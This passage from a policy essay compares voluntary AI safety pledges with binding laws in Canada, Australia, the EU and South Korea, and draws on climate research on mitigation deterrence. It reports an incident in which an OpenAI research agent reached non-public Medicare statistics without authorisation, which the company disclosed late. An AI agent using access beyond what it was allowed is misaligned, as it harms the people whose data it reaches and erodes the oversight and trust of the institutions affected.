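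Ministers presented the code as an interim measure, not a substitute for the law. The Government of Canada's *Voluntary Code of Conduct for Advanced Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a briefing note for answering questions in Parliament, called it a "critical bridge" until the act could come into force. More than 30 organisations had signed by the time of the note. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* said regulations under the act would probably address similar issues. Many early signatories, such as Cohere and BlackBerry, were Canadian. Google, Meta and OpenAI were not among them, so Canada had only the promises those companies had made elsewhere.

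Bill C-27 passed its second reading in April 2023 but was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament in January 2025, which ended the bill. Any replacement would have to start again as a new bill, according to the Canadian law firm MLT Aikins. The code probably did not cause the bill to fail. Committee members had spent more than a year on the bill, disputing its privacy provisions and complaining that the government had consulted too narrowly on AI. They may have felt less urgency because the code existed, but there is no direct evidence of this.

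The code probably mattered more after the bill lapsed. In March 2025 Champagne announced six new signatories and a guide to applying the code, the National Law Review reported. Mark Carney, who became prime minister that month, did not revive the bill after winning the April election. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June that the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. He also doubted that Canada could regulate effectively alone while the United States and China held back.

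The OECD's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2026), updated that July, still lists the code as a voluntary commitment. Solomon had economic and international reasons for moving away from regulation that would have existed without the code. But the code let the government point to an existing safety policy, which made the lack of a law easier to accept.

### Australia drops its guardrails

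Australia's government released a voluntary standard and a proposal for binding rules on the same day in September 2024. Its announcement, *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* (2024), proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and three ways of enacting them, including a dedicated AI law. The voluntary standard was meant to give businesses certainty "ahead of implementing mandatory guardrails". It was government guidance that companies could ignore, not a promise by any company, so it could displace a law only by making one seem less urgent.

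Support for a law grew at first. In November 2024 a Senate committee recommended dedicated legislation that would explicitly treat general-purpose models as high-risk, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024). But Ed Husic, the minister behind the guardrails, left his post after the May 2025 election. That August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing work on the guardrails and using AI-specific regulation only as "a last resort", Information Age reported. The commission estimated that AI could add 116 billion Australian dollars to the economy over a decade.

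In December 2025 the Australian Government put mandatory AI guardrails on hold, as business had wanted, according to *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025). In *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of its national AI plan, the government argued that existing laws were strong and largely applied to any technology. It promised voluntary guidance for businesses and a new AI Safety Institute, and said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation became necessary. In its April 2026 reply to the Senate committee, it added that the institute "will not be a regulator" (Australian Government, 2026).

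The two documents gave as reasons for dropping the guardrails that existing law was adequate and that AI was economically valuable. Neither gave company promises as a reason, so this is weak evidence that such promises displaced a law. It is better evidence that a voluntary measure can outlast the binding one it was meant to prepare for.

### After the Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's health insurance programme. OpenAI discovered the breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

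The breach exposed a gap in the existing laws the government had relied on. OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament in October that they could currently choose whether to report such breaches and would welcome a law requiring them to, according to *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* in The Standard. The Associated Press reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, carried by Boston 25 News. The Seoul commitments would have helped little, since they mention sharing sensitive information with a company's home government, which for OpenAI is the American one.

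On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported that all frontier companies operating in Australia would have to manage serious risks, maintain security during development and use, allow independent evaluation of their models, and quickly report rogue behaviour. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that one was to consider making it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

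The government was already planning legislation before it knew about the breach. In July the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* promised legislated AI standards, but mainly for the power and water use of large data centres. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) reported that the government also planned to cover copyright, education and labour rights, and that Anthropic had made its investment in Australia conditional on certainty about copyright. The breach therefore seems to have led ministers to add strict duties for frontier developers to a bill they already planned.

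Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee has since recommended giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to AI companies. The committee also wanted to stop regulators from using some of the information in compulsory incident reports to penalise the companies that file them, so that companies would have less reason to hide what happened. Regulators could still investigate independently. Ministers plan to introduce the bill in 2027, so Australian companies and their users do not have these protections yet.

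### Why the results differed

Promises by leading companies were not enough to stop legislation in Europe or South Korea, though both laws might have been stricter or come sooner without them. Canada shows that a government can keep a voluntary stopgap indefinitely after the bill meant to replace it dies. Australia might have done the same if an AI agent had not broken into one of its websites.

Market size probably explains part of the difference. A company would lose far more by leaving the EU than by leaving Canada or Australia, so European legislators could demand more. The smaller countries may also have benefited from European law without passing their own, since a company that assesses a model's risks for EU regulators will often sell the same model in Canada. This gives their governments a reason to delay legislation even if they do not rely on companies' promises. But European rules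 did not ensure that the Australian government heard promptly about the breach of its website.

The governments also linked their voluntary measures to legislation differently. In Europe, the legal duties had a start date whether or not anyone signed the code. In Canada and Australia, ministers put the voluntary measure into effect at once, but no legal duty could begin without further decisions by ministers or Parliament. A change of minister or a suspended Parliament was enough to leave only the voluntary measure in place. Four cases are too few to show how often this happens, particularly since all four governments had already proposed binding rules.

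| | Voluntary measure | Binding proposal | Reasons given for holding back | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Codes of conduct proposed by France, Germany and Italy in 2023; code of practice from 2025 | Duties on foundation models in the AI Act | Rules were untested | Duties since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| South Korea | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | AI Basic Act, passed December 2024 | Minimum regulation to help industry | In force since January 2026, with most fines and investigations deferred for at least a year |
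| Canada | Code for generative AI, September 2023 | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced June 2022 | After the bill died: economic benefits, and the difficulty of regulating alone | Bill died in January 2025; the code outlived it |
| Australia | Voluntary standard, September 2024 | Ten mandatory guardrails, proposed the same day | Existing laws were strong; AI would bring economic gains | Guardrails shelved in December 2025; new bill on frontier AI planned for 2027 |

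## Mitigation deterrence in climate policy and how far the comparison holds

Canada and Australia each introduced a voluntary AI measure as a step towards a law, and in both countries the voluntary measure outlasted the plan for the law. Climate researchers have for years studied a similar problem called mitigation deterrence, where mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

### How one climate measure can deter another

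*Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by Negative Emissions Technologies* (Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield, 2018) defines mitigation deterrence as the "prospect" that introducing another climate measure, or merely considering it, will reduce or delay mitigation. The paper is mainly about carbon removal, which means taking carbon dioxide out of the air, for example by planting forests or by using machines to filter out the gas and store it underground. Earlier writers had asked the same question about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and usually called the problem "moral hazard". That term comes from insurance, where people may build more houses on a flood plain because they can insure them. "Deterrence" also covers delays that nobody intended.

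Mitigation deterrence does little harm if the measure that replaces emissions cuts works as well as the cuts would have. Suppose a government plans to cut emissions by 100 million tonnes, then decides that future carbon removal can replace 30 million of them. If the removal works in full, the atmosphere ends up roughly as planned. If it removes only 10 million, the atmosphere holds 20 million tonnes more than planned, and a government that had expected this would have kept more of its cuts. The risk therefore grows with how much officials overestimate the substitute. Removal is also a poorer substitute when cuts serve other purposes, such as cleaning the air near a coal plant, which planting a forest elsewhere would not do.

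Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield doubt that better information for officials would be a sufficient remedy. Companies that own oil fields and refineries profit from anything that lets them keep using those assets, and they help to shape what officials believe about the alternatives. A new technology may even serve these companies best while it is only promised, since promising it costs far less than building it.

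The 2018 paper draws on Marxist political economy and implicates a political system built around markets and cheap fossil energy. A reader can reject that view and still accept that companies with a lot to lose from emission cuts have reason to exaggerate the alternatives. The mechanisms it describes are plausible, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't measure them. A theory that attributes delay to a whole political system would also fit almost any weak climate policy.

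### Thirty years of technological promises

McLaren and Markusson (2020), in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, looked for the pattern in the history of climate policy. They found five phases, each with its own way of stating the goal and its own technologies that people hoped would help meet it.

| Phase and main summit | How governments stated the goal | Technologies expected to help |
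|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere | Energy efficiency, forests, nuclear power |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Cut emissions by a percentage by a set date | Efficiency, switching fuels, carbon capture at power plants |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Limit the concentration of gases in the air | Carbon capture, and burning plants for energy while storing the carbon |
| Durban, 2011, and Doha, 2012 | Stay within a total budget of emissions | Carbon removal, mainly by burning plants and storing the carbon |
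| Paris, 2015 | Limit the rise in temperature | More carbon removal, including machines that filter air |

In their account, each technology first appeared as a way to meet a target more cheaply. After further delay, the models used to advise governments could no longer meet the target without it. These models calculate the cheapest route and give less weight to later costs. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a removal that costs $200 a tonne in 2070 counts as about $28 in 2030. A model would therefore select it over a cut that costs $50 in 2030, even though nobody has yet shown that the removal will work on the necessary scale.

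Carbon capture and storage, which was meant to keep up to 90 per cent of a fossil power plant's carbon dioxide out of the air, shows how a promise can replace a duty. For years officials approved new coal plants on condition that they were "carbon capture and storage ready", according to Green Alliance's *Wishful thinking about carbon removal is slowing down climate action* (2020). A plant could meet that condition without capturing any carbon dioxide. McLaren and Markusson write that the promise of readiness helped companies keep building fossil plants while carbon capture got little further than research facilities.

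The targets did not simply become weaker over these phases, since the Paris Agreement's aim of limiting warming to 1.5 °C is very demanding. But anyone could check in 2010 whether a country had met its 2010 target, whereas a temperature limit lets governments plan to exceed it for a while and bring the temperature down later with carbon removal.

McLaren and Markusson call these "technologies of prevarication", but they accept that many promises were sincere and that the delay may be visible only in hindsight. Their history is an interpretation that draws its national examples mainly from Britain, and it cannot show how fast governments would have cut emissions without the promises. High costs, public opposition and the financial crisis also held back carbon capture. Some promises were partly kept, since switching fuels lowered the emissions intensity of some countries.

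### An estimate of the emissions at stake

In 2020 the same research group at Lancaster University published an estimate of how much carbon mitigation deterrence could add to the atmosphere by 2100. It concerns a plausible worst case and has three parts:

- **Removal replaces cuts and then fails.** Scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C typically remove 71 to 281 billion tonnes of carbon this century, and up to 327 billion if they include air-filtering machines. If 70 per cent of that replaces emission cuts and none of it ever happens, the loss is 50 to 229 billion tonnes.
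- **Removal causes new emissions.** Oil companies can pump captured carbon dioxide into old fields to force out more oil, and growing energy crops can lead to land clearance elsewhere. This adds 25 to 134 billion tonnes.
- **Companies and governments skip cuts because they imagine that removal will make up for them.** About half of the necessary mitigation, some 543 billion tonnes, would cost more than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, a price at which future removal looks attractive. Subtracting the emissions that the 1.5 °C limit still allows, and the removal already in the scenarios, leaves 182 to 297 billion tonnes.

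The total is 371 to 545 billion tonnes, or more than thirty years of emissions at the late-2010s rate. The range is narrower than the three parts suggest because they offset one another. The more removal the scenarios already include, the fewer expensive cuts are left to skip. The extra carbon would add 0.6 to 0.9 °C of warming at a mid-range estimate of how strongly the climate responds, and up to 1.4 °C at the upper end.

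These figures show how large the problem could become, because the calculation assumes that carbon removal fails completely and that every remaining expensive cut is at risk. It also leaves out ways in which removal might help, such as better capture equipment that makes it cheaper to clean up factories. The 70 per cent comes from comparing models that minimise costs, so it is only indirect evidence of what governments do. *Beyond 'doing both'* (Markusson et al., 2025) draws on this estimate and a 2021 study to suggest that deterrence could push warming 0.3 to 1.5 °C past the 1.5 °C limit, a fivefold range that reflects how little is known about the effect.

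### What people do when they hear of another solution

Experiments on individuals have produced conflicting results. In a 2017 online experiment, 984 American adults read about carbon removal in general, about a particular method, or about neither, then reported how threatening they found climate change and how much they supported policies to cut emissions. Those who read about removal in general, about machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air, or about burning plants and storing the carbon saw climate change as less of a threat, and this lowered their support for cuts. The pattern was stronger among conservatives. Reading about planting forests did not have this effect, and it increased conservatives' support for cuts.

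The fall in support was indirect, which limits what can be concluded from it. Suppose that reading about removal lowers a person's sense of threat by 4 points on a 100-point scale, and that each lost point lowers support for cuts by half a point. The indirect effect is a fall of 2 points. If the same text also raises support by 1.5 points in another way, perhaps by making the problem seem solvable, total support falls by only half a point. The researchers found such offsetting effects in some groups. They also could not randomly assign people to feel more or less threatened, so the link between threat and support is a correlation.

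CLOSUP's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* describes two further experiments by some of the same researchers. One tested a message about removal alone in a national survey. The other compared messages about removal and about the effects of climate change, separately and together. The results were mixed, and the headline finding was that discussing removal does not reduce support for climate policy. According to the Ford School's account, the researchers had started with two opposite predictions, that people might wrongly think removal was enough, or that hearing about such an unusual remedy might make the danger seem more real.

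Studies of solar geoengineering fit the second prediction better. In a study of more than 650 people, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) told some participants about spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, then gave participants a chance to pay for emission reductions. Those who had heard about the particles paid for more, apparently because the idea alarmed them. Cherry and colleagues (2021) asked Americans how they would vote on a carbon tax and found no sign that information about solar geoengineering reduced support for it. Austin and Converse (2021) found little evidence that awareness of climate engineering weakened people's commitment to cutting emissions. Dörpmund et al. (2025) report that studies of carbon removal have produced conflicting results.

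One explanation is that reassuring remedies reduce demand for action and frightening ones increase it. An AI company's pledge could be either. "We test our models before release" sounds like a problem under control, while a promise to stop development if a model could help to build biological weapons implies that the company thinks this might happen. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, in which modest environmental action by companies reduced support for stricter rules, are closer to the AI case because they were about what companies do. But the climate experiments are a reason not to expect every pledge to have that effect.

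### Evidence from climate policy

Officials and companies matter more to the delay of climate policy than the average survey respondent, but researchers have studied them less. According to *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay* (Markusson, Buck and colleagues, 2024), a 2023 review by Wim Carton and colleagues found few studies of how deterrence works in practice in particular places. The 2024 article introduces a set of European case studies that try to fill the gap.

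One set of European Union rules lets member states use carbon absorbed by land and forests to offset emissions from transport and other sectors. A country that must cut 50 million tonnes and can count 5 million tonnes of absorption needs to cut only 45 million. This is the most direct evidence in the collection, because the rules themselves allow absorption to replace emissions cuts. Agribusiness and the biomass industry were the main lobbyists for an approach that blurs the line between removing carbon and cutting emissions.

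Denmark's climate plans give a surprisingly large role to biochar, a kind of charcoal that stores carbon in soil. The plans make it easier to continue highly industrialised livestock farming, though it is unclear whether producers can make enough biochar. Petrochemical companies describe a future in which they make plastic from carbon taken out of the air, which spares them from planning for lower production. In Switzerland, policymakers and others who knew about the risk of mitigation deterrence tended to answer that "we need all the options" and seldom discussed the risk itself.

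The cases show how deterrence could happen more clearly than they show that it did. Few of them identify a planned emissions cut that a government dropped because of carbon removal, as the test of a live proposal would require. Danish governments, for example, had reasons to protect farmers before anyone proposed biochar. Markusson and colleagues reply that deterrence is spread across many institutions and is hard to isolate in a single piece of evidence. That may be true, but it also makes the claim harder to refute.

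The two cases about measurement suggest that better checking makes a promise more valuable to the public but also easier to accept in place of something else. More accurate measurement of forests produced more carbon credits without necessarily storing more carbon, and buyers could use the extra credits to justify emissions elsewhere. In Britain, the lack of agreed standards has so far kept a market in biochar credits from growing. If outside audits make AI companies' pledges more credible, those pledges could also become easier to accept in place of a law. In the Swiss experiment on corporate self-regulation, only credible initiatives substantially reduced support for a law.

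Most people who promote carbon removal say that the world needs both removal and emission cuts. Markusson et al. argue that such statements often mean little. They place them on a scale, from a vague call to "do both", through statements that mention rapid cuts but emphasise removal, to statements that put cuts first. Even the last kind usually don't specify how large the cuts should be, when they should happen or which industries should make them. Markusson et al. recommend specifying all three and setting separate targets for cuts and for removal, so that progress on removal cannot hide a lack of progress on cuts. *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions* (Ampah, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that separate legal requirements could help prevent deterrence while allowing removal to grow.

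### What AI pledges and carbon removal have in common

The operator of a "capture ready" coal plant resembles an AI company with a safety framework, because both go ahead now and say what they will do later. For example, Anthropic's scaling policy treated security against state hackers as a future duty until 2026, when the company made it a recommendation to the industry. An official who relied on that duty in 2023 was in much the same position as one who approved a coal plant and was still waiting for the carbon capture equipment.

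The parallel is limited because the coal company needed a permit and the AI company did not. Readiness could persuade an official to grant the permit. A safety framework could only make creating a permit system seem less urgent, and that effect is harder to trace.

Officials can also cite a promise without believing much in it, as the British government did at the time of the Seoul summit. The companies' agreements could make delay more comfortable without anyone being deceived. McLaren and Markusson describe the same effect in climate policy.

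Governments have also promised to "do both" in AI policy, with voluntary commitments now and binding law later. Biden called the 2023 pledges a first step, and Canada called its code a "critical bridge" to a law. Both statements were vague by the standard that Markusson et al. apply to carbon removal. Neither committed to a date for the law, and the White House did not say which duties it should contain. The European Union was more precise because it set the duties and their starting date first.

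### Where the comparison breaks down

Removing carbon is a different act from cutting emissions, but a pledge and a law can require the same act. A company that promises to test its models and does so properly gives the public what a testing law would have required of that company. The main danger is therefore that the company will break its promise or that its rivals will make none, rather than that testing will prove technically impossible. A broken promise leaves the same gap between perceived and real value that worries climate researchers, but the company's conduct causes it. The climate comparison fits some pledges better. Researching a danger, for example, is a different act from withholding a dangerous model, and the 2023 pledges included a promise of such research.

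AI pledges also come from the companies that a law would regulate. Many hopes for carbon removal began with scientists and modellers who had no emissions to protect, so companies' motives are a more obvious problem in AI. But polluters have promised carbon removal too. McLaren (2020), in *Carbon Removal*, gives the examples of BP and the British farmers' union, both of which were relying on future removal.

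Climate policy measures emissions in tonnes, and governments agreed in Paris on a limit to warming, so researchers can at least try to calculate how much harm deterrence does. AI policy has no comparable unit of risk and no agreed limit. An observer can count how many years late a law is or compare the duties in two versions of a bill, but cannot total the resulting harm. This probably makes displacement easier to overlook, since no annual figure shows that a country is off course. It also makes displacement easier to allege, because nobody can check the size of the claim.

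Legislators can codify an AI pledge, as California did with safety frameworks. Codifying a plan to remove carbon would make the removal compulsory, but cutting emissions would still require a separate law.

Delay also has different effects in climate and AI policy. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so cutting emissions ten years late does not undo the emissions of those ten years. A late AI law can still cover every model that comes after it, but it cannot recall every copy of a model whose weights a company has already published or lost control of.

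Finally, the AI record is very short. McLaren and Markusson's five phases span almost thirty years of climate summits. AI companies have made public safety pledges to governments only since 2023, and some of the laws that followed have not yet taken effect. Three years is long enough to see a pledge outlast a bill, but too short to tell whether a delay in regulation is temporary or lasting.

| | Carbon removal | Voluntary environmental programmes | AI safety pledges |
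|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | Scientists, modellers, governments and polluters | The companies a law would regulate | The companies a law would regulate |
| Same act as the law would require | No | Often | Often |
| Main way it fails | The technology does not work at scale | Companies do too little or stay out | Companies do too little, change their minds or stay out |
| Agreed measure | Tonnes of carbon | Often tonnes of a pollutant | None |
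| Can legislators codify it? | Only as a separate duty | Yes | Yes |
| Length of record | About three decades | Several decades | Three years |

### A closer comparison

On most of these points, AI pledges look more like voluntary environmental programmes than like carbon removal or solar geoengineering. The German industry declaration of 1995, for example, came from the companies the government was about to regulate.

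The two comparisons lead to different predictions. If AI pledges work like environmental programmes, companies should promise more when a law looks likely, unless it looks so likely that they prepare for it instead, and they should let their promises lapse when the threat fades. A new government that wants a law should be able to pass one, as Germany's did with its energy tax in 1999, although industry may get a discount. Companies that already keep their promises should accept a law that binds their competitors.

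Several events fit this account. The 2026 White House accord came during a month when Congress was under unusual pressure. When federal legislation seemed remote, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. It also supported California's Senate Bill 53, which was close to its own practice.

If AI pledges work like carbon removal, the threat of a law matters less. We should expect new promises to replace old ones before anyone has checked whether the old ones worked, and the hardest duties to keep moving into the future. Some events also fit this account. The first comprehensive scores of the 2023 pledges appeared only in 2025, after companies had made new promises at Seoul. Legislators postponed SB 53's requirement for outside audits to 2030, and it was later removed from the bill.

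Environmental programmes are the better guide to what companies do, since they explain why pledges appear and lapse when they do. They are a weaker guide to governments that delay without any bargain. No AI company is known to have offered the British government a pledge in exchange for dropping a bill. Labour postponed its short bill in favour of a larger one that never appeared, so what took the place of a law was largely the government's own promise of a better one later. McLaren and Markusson describe a similar pattern in climate politics, where the expectation of better options in future excuses limited action now.

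### The case for keeping the climate comparison

Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield wrote that almost any measure could cause mitigation deterrence, not only geoengineering. Even another form of mitigation could cause it, such as a plan to develop new clean energy instead of building the kinds that already exist. Carbon removal is an imperfect example for AI because pledges and laws can require the same act, but that difference does not exclude AI pledges from the general idea.

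The concept also covers effects that the bargaining models miss. Those models involve a deal, so an investigator could in principle find the moment when an official accepted a company's offer. Climate researchers describe a slower process without a deal. A promise appears in speeches, plans and forecasts, and after some years officials take it for granted. An investigator who looked only for bargains would conclude that Canada's code had no effect, because the bill died for other reasons. An investigator using the climate comparison would also look at the period after the bill died, when the code made the absence of a law easier to accept.

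Mitigation deterrence is hard to disprove because the effect is so diffuse, and the European case studies have the same problem. The concept is most useful when it leads to something an observer can check, such as whether a law lets a promise count towards a duty, as European rules let absorbed carbon count against transport emissions.

In 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat signing a voluntary agreement as compliance, which would have had a similar effect, but the legislature did not accept the request. In the terms of the climate comparison, California kept separate accounts for voluntary commitments and legal duties. A future federal law that treated membership of a voluntary scheme as compliance would merge those accounts, and readers could see this in the bill's text without guessing at legislators' motives.
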